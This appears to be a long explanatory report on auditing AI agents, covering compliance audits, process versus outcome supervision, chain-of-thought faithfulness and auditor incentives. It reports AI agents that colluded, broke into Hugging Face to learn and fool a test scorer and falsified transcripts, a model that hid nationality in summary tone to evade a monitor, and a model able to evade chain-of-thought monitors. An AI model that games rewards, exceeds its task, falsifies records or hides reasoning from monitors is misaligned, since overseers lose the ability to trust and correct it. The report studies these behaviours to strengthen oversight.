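*Willful Disobedience* (Sharma, Barke and Zorn, 2026) reports an even higher rate of corrupt success. Of 58 runs in which Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet got a perfect score on τ²-bench, 48 (83%) contained at least one violation. This doesn't show that Claude 3.5 Sonnet behaved worse than GPT-5, because the two studies used different tasks and counted different things as violations.

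Sharma and colleagues used AgentPex, a tool that first has a language model extract rules from the agent's own instructions. For one airline run, it produced 68 rules about what the agent could write and 36 about the order of its steps. AgentPex also predicts which tool calls the customer's request should require. A language model then scores the trace against the rules and the predicted plan. An audit takes a little over two minutes and costs about two cents, so a company could afford to audit a large number of conversations.

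Of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's 723 violations, 449 broke the same format rule, which told the agent not to write to the customer and call a tool in the same message. This breach probably appears in nearly all of the 48 runs. Sharma and colleagues seem to say that it occurred in 128 of the model's 140 runs, which leaves 12 without it. Ten of those 12 must be the perfect-scoring runs that had no violations, so at least 46 of the 48 would include the breach. This calculation fails if their sentence means that 128 runs contained a violation of any kind, which it could.

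The breach is usually harmless, but it could do harm if the agent told a customer that it had cancelled a booking before the software confirmed the cancellation. Other violations in the two studies range from trivial to serious.

| Violation | Likely effect |
|---|---|
| The agent comments that an itinerary "now makes more sense" | Hardly any |
| The agent adds two prices without using the required calculator | None if the sum is right, a false total if it is wrong |
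| The agent transfers a customer to a human unnecessarily | Wasted time |
| The agent gives the wrong departure time | A long wait or a missed flight |
| The agent changes an account without checking who is asking | An impostor could take a customer's money or booking |

The share of runs with a violation depends heavily on which of these violations the auditor counts. Suppose an auditor reviews 100 runs that ended in a correct refund. In 70 of them, the only fault is text sent alongside a tool call. In another 8, the agent gives the wrong date for the refund, and in another 2 it skips the identity check. The auditor could report a violation rate of 80% if every rule counts, 10% if only false statements and missed safeguards count, or 2% if only security matters. Readers need to know which rules were counted to interpret any of these rates.

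An average compliance score can also hide the most serious violations. OpenAI's o4-mini scored 80.6 out of 100 for following the required order of steps, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 59.2. Much of the difference probably comes from the format rule, which o4-mini never broke. But o4-mini was the only one of the three models in the study that changed accounts without the required identity check. It did so seven times, so a bank would have good reason to prefer Claude 3.5 Sonnet despite its lower score.

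Cao and colleagues' gate also ignores severity, giving a run zero whether the agent transferred a customer unnecessarily or cancelled a ticket that didn't qualify. They suggest weighting violations by risk. AgentPex does take severity into account when it scores a run, but its rules overlap, so a run can lose marks more than once for the same mistake.

It is also unclear whether every item on AgentPex's list is a rule. In one run, a customer asked Claude 3.5 Sonnet to cancel two duplicate bookings, and it cancelled the right ones. AgentPex marked it down partly because it didn't look at the bookings again to confirm that the cancellations had worked. Sharma and colleagues defend this check on the grounds that a tool call can fail without warning. But the step came from the plan AgentPex had predicted, and an airline may not care about that step if its software already reports whether a cancellation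 went through.

Even a developer's instruction may be only advice. An agent told to use a calculator disobeys if it adds $248 and $259 without one, but the customer gets the right answer sooner. Sharma and colleagues want developers to separate mandatory rules from optional guidance in an agent's instructions. Otherwise, an auditor has to guess which violations the developer would care about, and staff may start ignoring the reports because so many are trivial.

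AgentPex was much less effective at finding wrong results. For a randomly chosen pair of one failed and one successful run, the tool's score for the agent's written output would be lower for the failed run about 68% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. With a cut-off of 65 out of 100, this score flagged only 48% of the failed runs. An agent can follow every visible rule in a conversation and still leave the wrong entry in the database. An overseer who replaced the database check with this kind of audit would miss many failures that the check catches.

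### What people find when they reconstruct the work

Automated audits need written rules, but much of what makes work good is never written down. In laboratory fieldwork for the research institute Data & Society, Passi and Singh watched a team of biologists and computer scientists give agents ordinary research tasks and then examine the results and logs.

A research team at first thought an agent had succeeded. Only when they reconstructed the analysis did they discover that it had used one fruit fly to represent the whole group. The lead researcher called the result "numerically right but methodologically wrong." He could recognise the problem because he knew how the laboratory calculates its averages. An auditor with the same log but no training in biology might have seen a program that ran correctly and produced a sensible number.

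Expert reviewers can also overlook an error. In another task, agents had to decide, for each frame of a video, whether a fly's leg was on the ground or moving through the air. The analysis smooths the leg's speed over time and treats anything above a threshold as movement. It also excludes frames in which the fly is standing still or grooming, so the agent must line up the leg data with a separate file that records when the fly is walking.

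The researcher's quick check was to plot the positions of the left and right front legs. They should move in opposite directions as the fly walks, so a plot in which they move together would reveal an error. But this check can miss an indexing mistake. Python counts from zero and MATLAB from one, so an agent that passes data between them without adjusting for this can attach every label to the wrong frame. The code still runs without errors, and the plot still looks plausible because the legs still alternate. Someone would probably have to compare a few labels with the video to find the mistake.

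Long records make auditing harder. Passi and Singh describe a test in which five cooperating agents had to find which two of the US cities where presidents were born are farthest apart from east to west. The agents exchanged 90 messages, totalling 7,230 words. An auditor may also have to piece together plans, tool calls and the agents' stored memory from different places, and the records may still not show why an agent chose a tool or ignored a limit.

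When several agents work together, a mistake can also arise between them. *AGENTCOLLABBENCH* (Mazumder, Roy Dipta and colleagues, 2026) describes a case where one agent specifies a verified piece of software and another specifies a different one. A third combines their instructions into a valid deployment file that leaves out the verified version. The file passes every check on the result, so an auditor would have to follow the original instruction from agent to agent to learn where it was lost.

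The laboratory study gives detailed examples but does not report how often reviewers catch or miss such errors. Its reviewers were also unusually well placed to find them, because they had designed the tasks and their job was to study the agents' failures. A customer-service manager with a hundred conversations to check in a morning would probably find fewer.

### Why did the agents attack Hugging Face?

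After an incident, the result may show what an agent did but not what it was trying to achieve. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 during a test of their hacking ability, the intrusion alone did not show whether they wanted to steal the answers to the test, gain access to more computers or cause damage.

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) concluded that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the test's scorer worked so that they could fool it. The agents were supposed to work separately, but about 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 joined the attack. Many had tasks that could not be solved in the way the instructions required. The benchmark's developers did not intend this, but they estimate that 30% to 40% of its target programs have the problem.

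The records also revealed a mistaken belief behind the attack, which an investigator could not have discovered from the damage to Hugging Face alone. Within hours of starting to communicate, the agents had worked out how to generate the correct answers. But they believed that the scorer would read their transcripts and reject any answer they had obtained improperly. OpenAI's version of the test had no such check, so the agents could have submitted the answers and received full marks.

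Much of the evidence for the motive comes from the agents' own reasoning, which can be unreliable, but their behaviour also supports that motive. Agents that could already generate the answers had little need to steal them. Some also risked failing their own tasks by running experiments so they could send the others information about the scorer.

Knowing why the agents cheated changes which remedies look useful. Better protection for the answer key would have done little to stop agents that already had the answers. Removing the impossible tasks would have taken away one of their main reasons to cheat. Clearer instructions alone might not have helped much, because METR found that agents joined the attack even though they recognised it was outside their assigned task.

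Two METR employees and a colleague from the research organisation Redwood Research spent only six days investigating at OpenAI. They had about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of words or word fragments long, and more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had exchanged. METR estimates that this material covered a little over 90% of the agents' activity on their main message board in the week of the attack.

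Nobody could read all of this in six days, so the investigators gave much of the analysis to agents running OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and checked what they could by hand. The AI analysts overlooked a large amount of data in one early draft and reported nonexistent differences between two sets of transcripts. They also tended to adopt the point of view of the agent they were reading about, and one described a malicious and deceptive act without making clear that it was either.

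This is a more serious version of the problem with GPT-5 as a judge, because about 5% of the agents involved in the attack were GPT-5.6 Sol. METR noticed no lies in the analysis but isn't confident it would have caught them. The attacking agents had also falsified parts of about 7% of the transcripts. The cases METR found were small and obvious tests, but it couldn't rule out subtler changes.

OpenAI chose the dates of the investigation, agreed the list of questions with METR, and could remove non-public information from the report. METR states that, except in cases marked in the text, OpenAI removed nothing important to the report's conclusions. METR took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth about $400,000. It also admits that in making some drafting decisions it considered the risk that a harsh report would discourage companies from inviting outsiders in.

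METR had earlier proposed a broader investigation, which could take weeks or months. According to The Decoder, investigators would examine whether particular training runs had reinforced the misbehaviour and whether the developer's planned countermeasures would address the cause. The six-day investigation covered neither question. The transcripts showed that agents knew the attack was out of bounds and went ahead, but investigators would need to study the models' training to find out why they did so.

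## Should models be trained on final results or on approved steps?

A developer who wants an agent to follow rules has to decide what to reward in training. With *outcome supervision*, the developer rewards a model only for its final result. With *process supervision*, the developer rewards individual steps that a person, a program or another model has judged sound. A step is usually a line of written working in mathematics, or a message or tool call for an agent.

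### A right answer with wrong reasoning

In *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (2022), Uesato, Kushman and colleagues at DeepMind tested language models on school arithmetic. One problem was to find how many face masks a man uses every two days if he goes out three times a day and changes his mask twice each time. One model correctly worked out that he uses 3 × 2 = 6 masks a day, but then wrote that he "goes out 6 face masks every day" and that there are "2 days in a day". It multiplied 6 by 2 and gave the correct answer, 12.

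| Part of the solution | Outcome supervision | Process supervision |
|---|---|---|
| He uses 3 × 2 = 6 masks a day | No separate reward | 1 |
| There are "2 days in a day", so 6 × 2 = 12 | No separate reward | 0 |
| Final answer: 12 | 1 | 0, because it follows a mistake |

Suppose another attempt uses the right method but ends with 6 × 2 = 14. Outcome supervision gives the whole solution 0. Process supervision gives the first line 1 and the second line 0, so the training signal identifies the wrong line. This is more useful when a solution has thirty lines and one mistake.

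People can't mark every attempt a model makes in training, so developers often train a second model, called a *reward model*, to predict the marks. An answer-level reward model learns from solutions marked by whether the final answer is right, and a step-level one learns from solutions with each step marked. Developers can use either kind to pick the best of many finished solutions or to supply the rewards in training. Picking solutions doesn't change the model that wrote them, but in training that model can learn to exploit the reward model's weaknesses.

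### Ought's case for supervising steps

One argument for process supervision, made by Stuhlmüller and Byun at Ought in 2022, is that it works where nobody can observe the outcome in time. In their example, an AI system helps someone decide whether to take iron supplements. It could clarify the question, search for studies, check whether each study's participants resemble the person, discard the badly designed studies and combine the rest. A supervisor can judge each step soon after the system takes it, even if the effect on the person's health takes years to appear. Engineers similarly expected the James Webb Space Telescope to unfold correctly because they understood the plan and its parts, although nobody had launched one before.

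The other argument is about safety. A sufficiently capable system trained to raise an outcome measure will eventually tamper with a sensor if that is the easiest way to raise the measure. Stuhlmüller and Byun think a developer can avoid this by building the system from parts whose roles people understand and judging each part by how well it fills its role.

This argument seems right about tampering but too optimistic about gaming in general. A supervisor's approval of a step is also a score, and a model can learn to write steps that merely look sound. But process supervision does remove a reason to manipulate later events. Uesato and colleagues imagine an assistant rewarded for its users' total satisfaction. It might steer them towards tastes that are easier to satisfy. If supervisors instead reward each action on its own, the assistant gains no reward from a later change in the users' tastes.

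Process supervision also requires someone to know what a good step looks like. Uesato and colleagues point out that a developer can train a system to lay out computer chips by measuring each chip's area and power consumption. To reward the steps instead, the developer would need detailed expert knowledge of chip design.

Stuhlmüller and Byun, of Ought, conceded that outcome supervision will usually do better on any single metric. In end-to-end training, a developer can start with a sensible division of the work, then adjust all the parts together to raise one overall score. The score improves, but the parts gradually stop doing the separate jobs that people understood. Stuhlmüller and Byun acknowledged that end-to-end systems had already replaced more structured ones in image recognition and language processing. They expected strong pressure to do the same elsewhere, and thought most systems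 would end up somewhere between outcome and process supervision.

### The first experiments

Uesato and colleagues compared the methods on GSM8K, a set of school word problems. They measured how often the system gave a wrong answer and, among its right answers, how often human raters found a wrong step. For each problem, the system picked one of 96 attempts, either by taking the most common answer or by using a reward model.

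| Training | How the system picked an attempt | Wrong answers | Right answers with a wrong step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rewards for right answers | Most common answer | 23.5% | 19.8% |
| Imitation of human solutions | Most common answer | 22.3% | 11.4% |
| Rewards for right answers | Answer-level reward model | 16.6% | 12.4% |
| Imitation of human solutions | Answer-level reward model | 14.8% | 4.4% |
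| Imitation of human solutions | Step-level reward model | 14.1% | 3.5% |
| Imitation, then rewards from the answer-level model | Answer-level reward model | 12.7% | 3.4% |
| Imitation, then rewards from the step-level model | Step-level reward model | 12.9% | 3.8% |

Models rewarded for right answers solved nearly as many problems as models trained to imitate complete human solutions, but their reasoning was worse. Rewarding answers also took far less human work, since an answer is a few characters long and a solution can run to hundreds. The figures for reasoning are rough because raters often disagreed. The 19.8% error rate would be 7.9% if a mistake counted only when both raters saw it, and 31.7% if one rater was enough. The comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of rewarding steps, since imitating human solutions differs from earning rewards for one's own steps.

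The last two rows compare the two kinds of reward model, and there is hardly any difference. The likely reason is that Uesato and colleagues' answer-level reward model behaved much like one trained on steps. It was trained only on final answers, but its verdicts matched the human marks for steps 85% of the time and the final-answer marks only 77% of the time. Recognising a bad step was probably easier for the model than working out the answer. They warn that this may not happen in other fields, where bad steps are less likely to spoil the result. For example, a refund agent that skips the identity check will usually still cancel the right booking.

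Six months later, OpenAI published a much larger comparison, *Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023). It used about 800,000 human ratings of individual steps in 75,000 solutions to harder competition problems. The step-level reward model estimates the chance that each step is correct and multiplies these chances to score the whole solution. A five-step solution with a 98% chance at each step scores about 0.90. If one step's chance falls to 20%, the score falls to about 0.18.

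The system solved 78.2% of a set of 500 problems when the step-level model chose among many attempts at each. In another test, the system made 100 attempts at each of 234 questions from recent science and mathematics exams. The step-level model picked a correct solution 72.9% of the time, compared with 63.8% for the answer-level model and 61.3% for a majority vote.

The two reward models had been trained on different data. OpenAI had mostly shown its human raters convincing but wrong solutions, because these revealed more about the step-level model's mistakes. The answer-level model was trained on about ten times as many solutions, sampled at random. Lightman and colleagues therefore ran a smaller experiment in which both kinds of model were trained on the same solutions, and the large step-level model marked them in place of human raters. Training on step marks still gave better results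 at every quantity of data. Lightman and colleagues think Uesato's team found no clear advantage for step marks in the earlier study because it used too few of them, from only 1,560 solutions.

### Better answers and safer behaviour

An *alignment tax* is the performance a developer loses by making a system safer. Lightman and colleagues also argued that process supervision has a negative alignment tax, because it is inherently safer and gives better answers.

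Their experiments support only the claim about answers. They scored every selected solution by its final answer and never used the step-level model to train the model that wrote the solutions. The claim about safety rests on the argument that rewarding reasoning people endorse is better than relying on results as a stand-in for good behaviour. That may be true, but testing it would require an experiment in which bad behaviour earns a higher score.

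Even the measurements of reasoning by Uesato and colleagues are only indirectly about safety, because they show whether a student could trust the model's working. An agent could reason flawlessly about how to get an ineligible refund past a fraud check, and one that reasons badly might still refuse every ineligible refund. A developer who wants better answers should look at success rates on new tasks, while one who wants safer behaviour should count violations on tasks where breaking a rule would help the agent succeed.

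### Why DeepSeek rewarded only the answer

The evidence on rewarding final answers soon changed with *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), in which the Chinese company DeepSeek described training a model called R1-Zero with rewards for correct final answers and for putting its reasoning between the required markers. A program checked the answers to mathematics problems and ran tests on code. Nobody judged the reasoning, partly because DeepSeek suspected that human ways of solving problems would limit what the model could discover.

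For each question, the model wrote 16 solutions. DeepSeek then compared each solution's reward r with the group's average:

A = (r − average reward) / standard deviation of the rewards.

Suppose that 4 of the 16 solutions are correct, and ignore the format reward. The average reward is 0.25, the standard deviation is about 0.43, and A is about 1.7 for a correct solution and −0.6 for a wrong one. Training makes solutions with a positive A more likely, including any faulty lines in them. The face-mask solution would have received the same reward as one with perfect reasoning.

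R1-Zero's success rate on AIME, a US mathematics competition for school students, nevertheless rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training. On 500 problems from the same collection that Lightman's team used, its success rate per attempt was 95.9%. R1-Zero was a newer and different model from the one Lightman's team used, so this isn't a controlled comparison of training methods. But it showed that a developer could get very good answers without step marks.

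DeepSeek had tried step-level rewards early in the project and given them up. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026) summarises the reasons. Steps in general reasoning were hard to define, and intermediate steps were hard to check for correctness. If a model did the judging, the model in training learned to exploit the judge's mistakes, and retraining the judge complicated the process.

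DeepSeek was just as worried that models would exploit answer-level reward models, and it avoided those too for reasoning tasks. The main contrast was therefore between a fixed program and a learned judge. Programs could check answers but not arbitrary lines of reasoning. When DeepSeek later needed to reward general helpfulness, it used learned reward models, but only in the last 400 of 1,700 training steps, because it found that the model could learn to game them if they were used for longer.

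*Toward Honest Language Models for Deductive Reasoning* (2025) reports similar trouble. It describes attempts to split reasoning by sentence, line or special tag, and to score the pieces with a language model, rules that matched intermediate values, or measures of the model's uncertainty. None of these gave a useful training signal across three model sizes and two problem sets. A reward that seemed plausible for linear algebra also looked very different from one for logic. *VeriGate* (2026) is more positive about using step-level reward models to locate errors, but warns that a model trained directly against one can exploit its systematic flaws.

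Training models on automatically checked answers became common under the name *reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards*. One answer key can mark millions of attempts, and flattery doesn't affect a program's grading. *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* (2025) credits the method with notable progress but considers it weak at capturing intermediate steps. DeepSeek also admitted that it had no reliable check for tasks such as writing, and that scaling up the method for those tasks remained an open problem.

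DeepSeek trained R1-Zero without any reward for its reasoning, and as a result the reasoning mixed English and Chinese and was hard to read. For the final R1 model, DeepSeek added a reward for the proportion of words in the right language. This made the reasoning more readable but slightly reduced performance, a trade that an auditor who has to read the reasoning might gladly accept.

### Can a model learn good steps from totals?

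A score for the whole run seems to contain much less information than a score for each step. Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025), in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, prove that the disadvantage can be smaller than it looks. In their setting, each of a run's H steps earns a true reward, and outcome supervision reveals only the sum,

R = r₁ + r₂ + … + r_H.

The learner fits step rewards so that their totals come as close as possible to the reported totals. Suppose a run's total is 2 if the agent both looks up the booking and confirms the details, 1 if it does only one of these, and 0 if it does neither. From enough varied runs, the learner can infer that each step is worth 1.

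The difficulty is that training changes how the model behaves, so the data come from an older version. Imagine a task with 20 steps and two options at each. The old model chose at random, and the new one always takes the better option. The new model takes any given option at most twice as often as the old one did. But its complete sequence of 20 choices is 2²⁰, or about a million, times as likely as before. Researchers had feared that learning from totals would suffer from the larger ratio. Jia and colleagues show that the smaller ratio is enough. With n runs, the error in predicting how well the new model will do is at most proportional to

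H^(3/2) × √(C × log(M/δ) / n),

where C is the ratio for single steps, M is the number of reward formulas the learner considers, and δ is the chance that the guarantee fails. To keep this bound fixed when tasks become ten times as long, a developer would need 1,000 times as many runs. That is a lot of data, but far less than if the requirement doubled with every step.

The result depends on three assumptions: the total is the sum of the true step rewards, the true reward formula is among those the learner considers, and the old runs include enough examples of what the new model will do. The last assumption is a problem for language models because, if every word counts as an action, the situation at each step includes all the text so far, and the ratio for a single step can be as large as the ratio for the whole sequence. Jia and colleagues acknowledge this when they discuss a method for training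 on people's preferences.

The assumption about the total matters most for safety. If the airline scores only the final database, skipping an identity check doesn't lower the total, and the model can't learn from any amount of data that skipping it was wrong. The theorem covers how efficiently a model can learn from its reward, not whether that reward includes everything the developer cares about.

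Jia and colleagues also analyse a common way to produce step rewards without human marks. The developer lets a model finish the task many times from the same point and counts how often it succeeds. If a step raises the chance of success from 60% to 75%, its *advantage* is 15 percentage points. They prove that rewarding each step by its advantage leads to the same best behaviour as rewarding the outcome, whereas rewarding it by the chance of success after the step, here 75%, can lead to worse behaviour. Rewarding steps by their advantage may make training more efficient, but the step rewards also leave out whatever the outcome check leaves out.

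### Rewarding foresight with MONA

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, propose a form of process supervision meant to improve safety even when the overseer can't recognise bad behaviour. The name stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". In ordinary reinforcement learning, training favours an action according to its own reward plus the rewards that follow:

r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

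Here γ, between 0 and 1, reduces the weight of later rewards. MONA replaces all the later terms with an overseer's judgement of how useful the action will be:

r₁ + approval₁.

The overseer makes this judgement without seeing what the action led to. A model can still learn to plan ahead, but training only rewards plans that make sense to the overseer, so it no longer encourages harmless-looking actions that would let the model cheat later.

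In one experiment at Google DeepMind, a Gemini 1.5 Flash model assessed invented loan applications in two steps. It first rewrote the application without the applicant's nationality, while a monitor penalised any mention of nationality. It then decided whether to approve the loan based only on the rewritten text. The researchers had built the data so that the correct decision matched the applicant's cash flow 70% of the time and their nationality every time.

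Under ordinary training, the model achieved a score that should have been impossible without using nationality, and the monitor found almost nothing to penalise. The model had learned to convey nationality through the tone of its summaries. It described the finances of a Welsh teacher who earned $61,468 and spent $61,113 favourably, but for an English teacher with the same figures, it stressed how little money was left. When the researchers swapped the nationalities and changed nothing else, the model's performance fell sharply.

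With MONA, the later decision had no effect on the reward for the summary, so hiding information in the summary could not increase that reward. The model scored about as well as was possible without using nationality, and swapping nationalities made no difference. The monitor's penalty doesn't seem to have caused the concealment in ordinary training, because the model behaved much the same when the researchers accidentally rewarded it for mentioning nationality.

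The designers wanted MONA's lower score in this experiment, but the method can also prevent a model from learning good strategies that its overseer doesn't understand. In 2016, the Go program AlphaGo played a move against Lee Sedol that experts first took for a blunder and later considered brilliant. Farquhar and colleagues think a MONA agent would find such a move difficult, if not impossible, to learn. Well before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, the researchers advised against using MONA for the systems of early 2025 because of this drawback, and recommended improving monitoring first.

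The protection also disappears if the overseer's approval depends on results. In a variation of the loan experiment, a fixed copy of the model completed each application, and the researchers used the resulting decision to score the summary. The model again learned to hide nationality in the tone of its summaries. Estimating a step's value from later success may help a developer get better answers, but it can bring back the behaviour that MONA is designed to prevent.

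MONA also does nothing to prevent cheating within a single step. A coding model could still write a program that recognises the test cases and returns the expected answers, and a chatbot could flatter its user. The language-model experiments had only two steps, and Farquhar and colleagues studied longer sequences only in a simple simulated grid. It is therefore uncertain how well the method works for an agent that takes hundreds of actions.

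### Step rewards for long agent tasks

Final rewards are less informative on long tasks. If an agent succeeds once in 1,000 attempts, a group of 16 attempts has about a 1.6% chance of containing a success. In DeepSeek's formula, a group in which every attempt fails provides no training signal. Step rewards could help here, but neither Lightman's results nor DeepSeek's show whether they do. Lightman's results come from mathematics, and DeepSeek had done little large-scale training on software engineering because each attempt took so long to evaluate.

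*Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) explains why results from mathematics may not carry over to agents. Whether an agent's action was correct is often unclear when it acts, so developers have to estimate it from what happens later, which can be slow and imprecise. Rerunning a 50-step task 20 times from each step takes 1,000 runs, and an estimated success rate near 50% would still have a standard error of about 11 percentage points. That is too large to detect a step that improves the chance of success by 2 points. Rerunning also requires returning the environment to an earlier state, which is impossible in a conversation with a real customer.

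*Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* instead proposes having a program check each step. Every operation has declared types for its inputs and outputs, and the program confirms that the step matches those types. This requires no human marking, and there is no learned judge for the model to exploit. But a refund amount can still pass the check if it is a number of the wrong size.

For the refund agent, the airline could write a program that confirms the agent ran an identity check before opening the reservation. It would still have to combine the program's result with the reward for a correct database. If it added the two, and gave 1 for the right result and 0.2 for each identity check, a run with seven checks and no refund would score 1.4, more than the 1.2 for a correct refund with one check. Multiplying them prevents this, because the agent then gets 1 only if it runs the check and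 reaches the right result, and repeated checks add nothing. Multiplying also makes rewards rarer, which slows learning early in training.

The airline could not write a similar program to decide whether the agent had explained the refund honestly. It would need a person or a model to judge that, and the agent could learn to exploit the judge's mistakes.

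## How do process audits fail?

An auditor can read the refund agent's explanations correctly and still reach the wrong verdict. The airline's files may describe safeguards that nobody uses, and the agent's written reasoning may not be what produced its decision. The auditor may depend on the airline for work, or may have examined a version of the agent that the airline has since replaced. Sometimes the agent follows every approved step, but the steps do little good.

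### Documents that replace practice

*The Audit Society* (1997), by the accounting scholar Michael Power, describes how auditing spread from company accounts to medicine, technology, teaching and the environment from the early 1980s, and attributes the growth to political demands for accountability. Auditors can't sit in on every lesson or operation, so they usually check the organisation's own system of control: whether it has a written procedure, whether staff kept records, and whether a manager signed them. The organisation then has a reason to produce whatever the auditors can check. It may set up an office that satisfies them while everybody else works as before, or it may change the work to make it easier to audit. Power subtitled the book *Rituals of Verification* because an audit can reassure people even if the auditors learned nothing from it.

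Dealing with the records also takes time away from other work. Power mentions a colleague, Paul Preston, who was due to spend the summer of 1996 reading paperwork from a national assessment of university research instead of doing his own research.

Power explains how this happens, but not how often. In *Twenty-five years of the audit society* (2024), he responds to critics who said he had relied too much on Britain and tended to "sample on the dependent variable", that is, to choose cases where the effect was already present. Someone who studies only empty audits can't estimate what share of all audits are empty.

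The US Department of Justice's *Georgia Tech Research Corporation Agrees to Pay $875,000* describes one recent case from computer security. The university contractor had to give the Defense Department a cybersecurity score to win contracts, and in December 2020 it reported a campus-wide score of 98. The government alleged that the campus had no single IT system to which the score could apply, and that the score described a "fictitious" environment. It also alleged that a laboratory doing sensitive cyber-defence research ran no antivirus software until December 2021. The contractor settled, and no court has found it liable. The case was brought by two former members of the university's cybersecurity team, who were able to compare the reported score with the actual computers.

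A certificate from an outside body can also be unreliable. The inspector general of the US Securities and Exchange Commission, SEC OIG (2026), reports that a data-centre executive had an employee send the agency an updated certification letter containing misrepresentations, five years after an earlier letter from the same certifying body. Under a deferred prosecution agreement, the defendant must pay $1 million in restitution and a $500,000 penalty.

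An employer can obtain a legally required audit of an AI system without anyone examining how the system treats people. New York City's Local Law 144 requires employers that use automated hiring tools to obtain an independent bias audit every year. In *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) collected 116 of these audits, which they believe were all those published by early November 2024. When there is too little data from real applicants, the law allows auditors to use test data, and some auditors produced the applicants' scores with a random-number function. Random scores will give men and women roughly equal results however biased the tool is, but the employer still has the required document. Test data was fairly rare, appearing in 16% of the audit reports.

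The city's own checks were also weak. According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), the responsible agency reviewed 32 published audits and found one problem, while the State Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same audits. The agency did not use its formal workbook for such reviews or consult the city's technology office, though it could have done both.

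The remedy is for auditors to choose their own evidence and test the practice directly. An airline's auditor could open a test account, ask the refund agent for a refund without giving any proof of identity, and see whether the money arrives. Suspiciously uniform results also warrant further investigation. If each honest audit has just a 5% chance of finding an incident, the chance that 100 independent audits all find none is 0.95^100, or about 0.6%. Mondaq's *The Delve Scandal* raises the concern about uniform results in the case of Delve, a start-up that helps companies obtain security reports. A whistleblower accused Delve of fabricating evidence of controls for hundreds of customers, and Delve disputes aspects of the allegations.

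### Reasoning that doesn't explain the answer

A language model's *chain of thought* is the reasoning it writes before it answers. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) describes this reasoning as faithful when the prompt affects the answer through it. The prompt can also affect the answer directly, so the reasoning can look like a record of how the model reached its answer but leave out part of the prompt's influence. For example, if someone adds a misleading hint to a question, the model may change its answer to match the hint while its reasoning stays almost the same and never mentions the hint.

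Suppose the refund agent approves an ineligible refund after a customer says she is a journalist, but its reasoning mentions only her illness. An auditor who reads that reasoning will look for a mistake about the illness and miss the special treatment she received as a journalist.

Researchers have several ways to test for this. *Does Inference Scaling Improve Reasoning Faithfulness?* (2026) lists some of them:

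- Ask for the answer without any reasoning. If it doesn't change, the reasoning may have been unnecessary.
- Replace the reasoning with meaningless filler and see whether the answer survives.
- Reword the reasoning but keep its meaning. The answer should stay the same.

A model can fail one of these tests even when its explanation is true. Someone asked for 7 × 8 can correctly explain the multiplication, even though they would have said 56 without explaining it. The tests are more informative for hard questions, which the model can't answer without working through them.

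*Do Models Know Why They Changed Their Mind?* (2026) examined cases in which a model gave opposite answers to the same question under different conditions. It compared the models' reasoning after removing the closing statement of what the model had relied on. Pairs with opposite answers were 96% as similar as pairs with the same answer. GPT-4o was the only model whose reasoning became significantly less similar when its answer changed. This suggests that an auditor who skims the reasoning could easily miss what decided the answer. The reasoning may still have mattered, because two good arguments can share nearly all their facts and differ in one decisive sentence.

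*Lie to Me* (2026) cites a more encouraging study, in which models trained to reason at length were substantially more faithful than ordinary ones. But that study used only one kind of hint, which exploited the model's tendency to agree with its user.

Developers can also make the reasoning less informative by rewarding a model for reasoning that looks acceptable. The reward can teach the model to behave better, or merely to stop mentioning bad behaviour. Suppose an agent breaks a rule in 100 of 1,000 runs and mentions it in 60 of them. A monitor that reads the reasoning catches those 60 and misses the other 40, so about 4% of the 940 runs it passes contain a violation. The developer then penalises such mentions in training. If violations fall to 80 per 1,000 runs but mentions fall to 8, the monitor misses 72 violations, and about 7% of the runs it passes contain one. Violations have fallen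 by 20%, but a manager who counts flagged runs would think they had fallen by 87%.

This is a reason to keep judgements of the reasoning out of the reward, although doing so doesn't guarantee honest reasoning. The model in Google DeepMind's loan experiment hid nationality in its summaries even without a penalty for mentioning it.

OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published with GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, states that the model is less monitorable than GPT-5.6 Sol, meaning that an overseer is less able to detect misbehaviour from what it writes and does. Gizmodo quotes the model's safety card, which describes the decrease in monitorability as "substantial". Astra has more control over its chain of thought than Sol and is less likely to include incriminating information in it. OpenAI concludes that models of this class could evade its monitors under adversarial conditions, and that auditors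 need methods beyond reading the chain of thought.

Most of this evidence comes from tests in which OpenAI told the model to evade monitoring, so it shows that the model can do so, not that it tends to without being told. OpenAI also reports that Astra respects security boundaries better than Sol and received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour in a simulation with more than 54,000 internal tasks. Both claims may well be true, but if the flags depended partly on what the model wrote in its reasoning, some of the drop could come from less revealing reasoning, as in the example of the 1,000 runs.

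Future designs could leave auditors with even less to read. Astra uses a *looped Transformer*, which passes information through the same layers repeatedly, so a model can do more work without producing text. The safety experts who spoke to Fortune (2026) worried less about Astra's own reasoning than that other companies would follow its example and take the technique further, until people could no longer follow a model's reasoning at all. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, urged the company to lead work on an industry-wide standard.

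Auditors can rely less on stated reasoning if they test it against behaviour. *Position* (2026), a paper on self-consistency in language models, describes a test that changes the factor presented as decisive and checks whether the answer changes as the reasoning implies. If the refund agent gives the customer's illness as its reason for approving a request, the auditor can rerun the request without the illness. If the agent still approves it, illness wasn't the deciding factor. Auditors also need tool logs that the surrounding software writes and the agent can't edit, because OpenAI's agents falsified parts of some transcripts during the attack on Hugging Face.

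### Auditors who need the company's business

An auditor may notice a problem and still leave it out of the report. In many industries, a company chooses and pays its own auditor, so an auditor known for strict reports may lose clients.

Suppose an auditor earns $500 a year from a factory and expects to lose five years of fees if it reports a violation. Reporting the violation would then cost the auditor $2,500. If a regulator rechecks one report in ten and always detects a false one, the penalty for a false report has to exceed $25,000 to make honest reporting more profitable. If the factory has no say in who audits it, an honest report costs the auditor no future fees, and a much smaller penalty may be enough.

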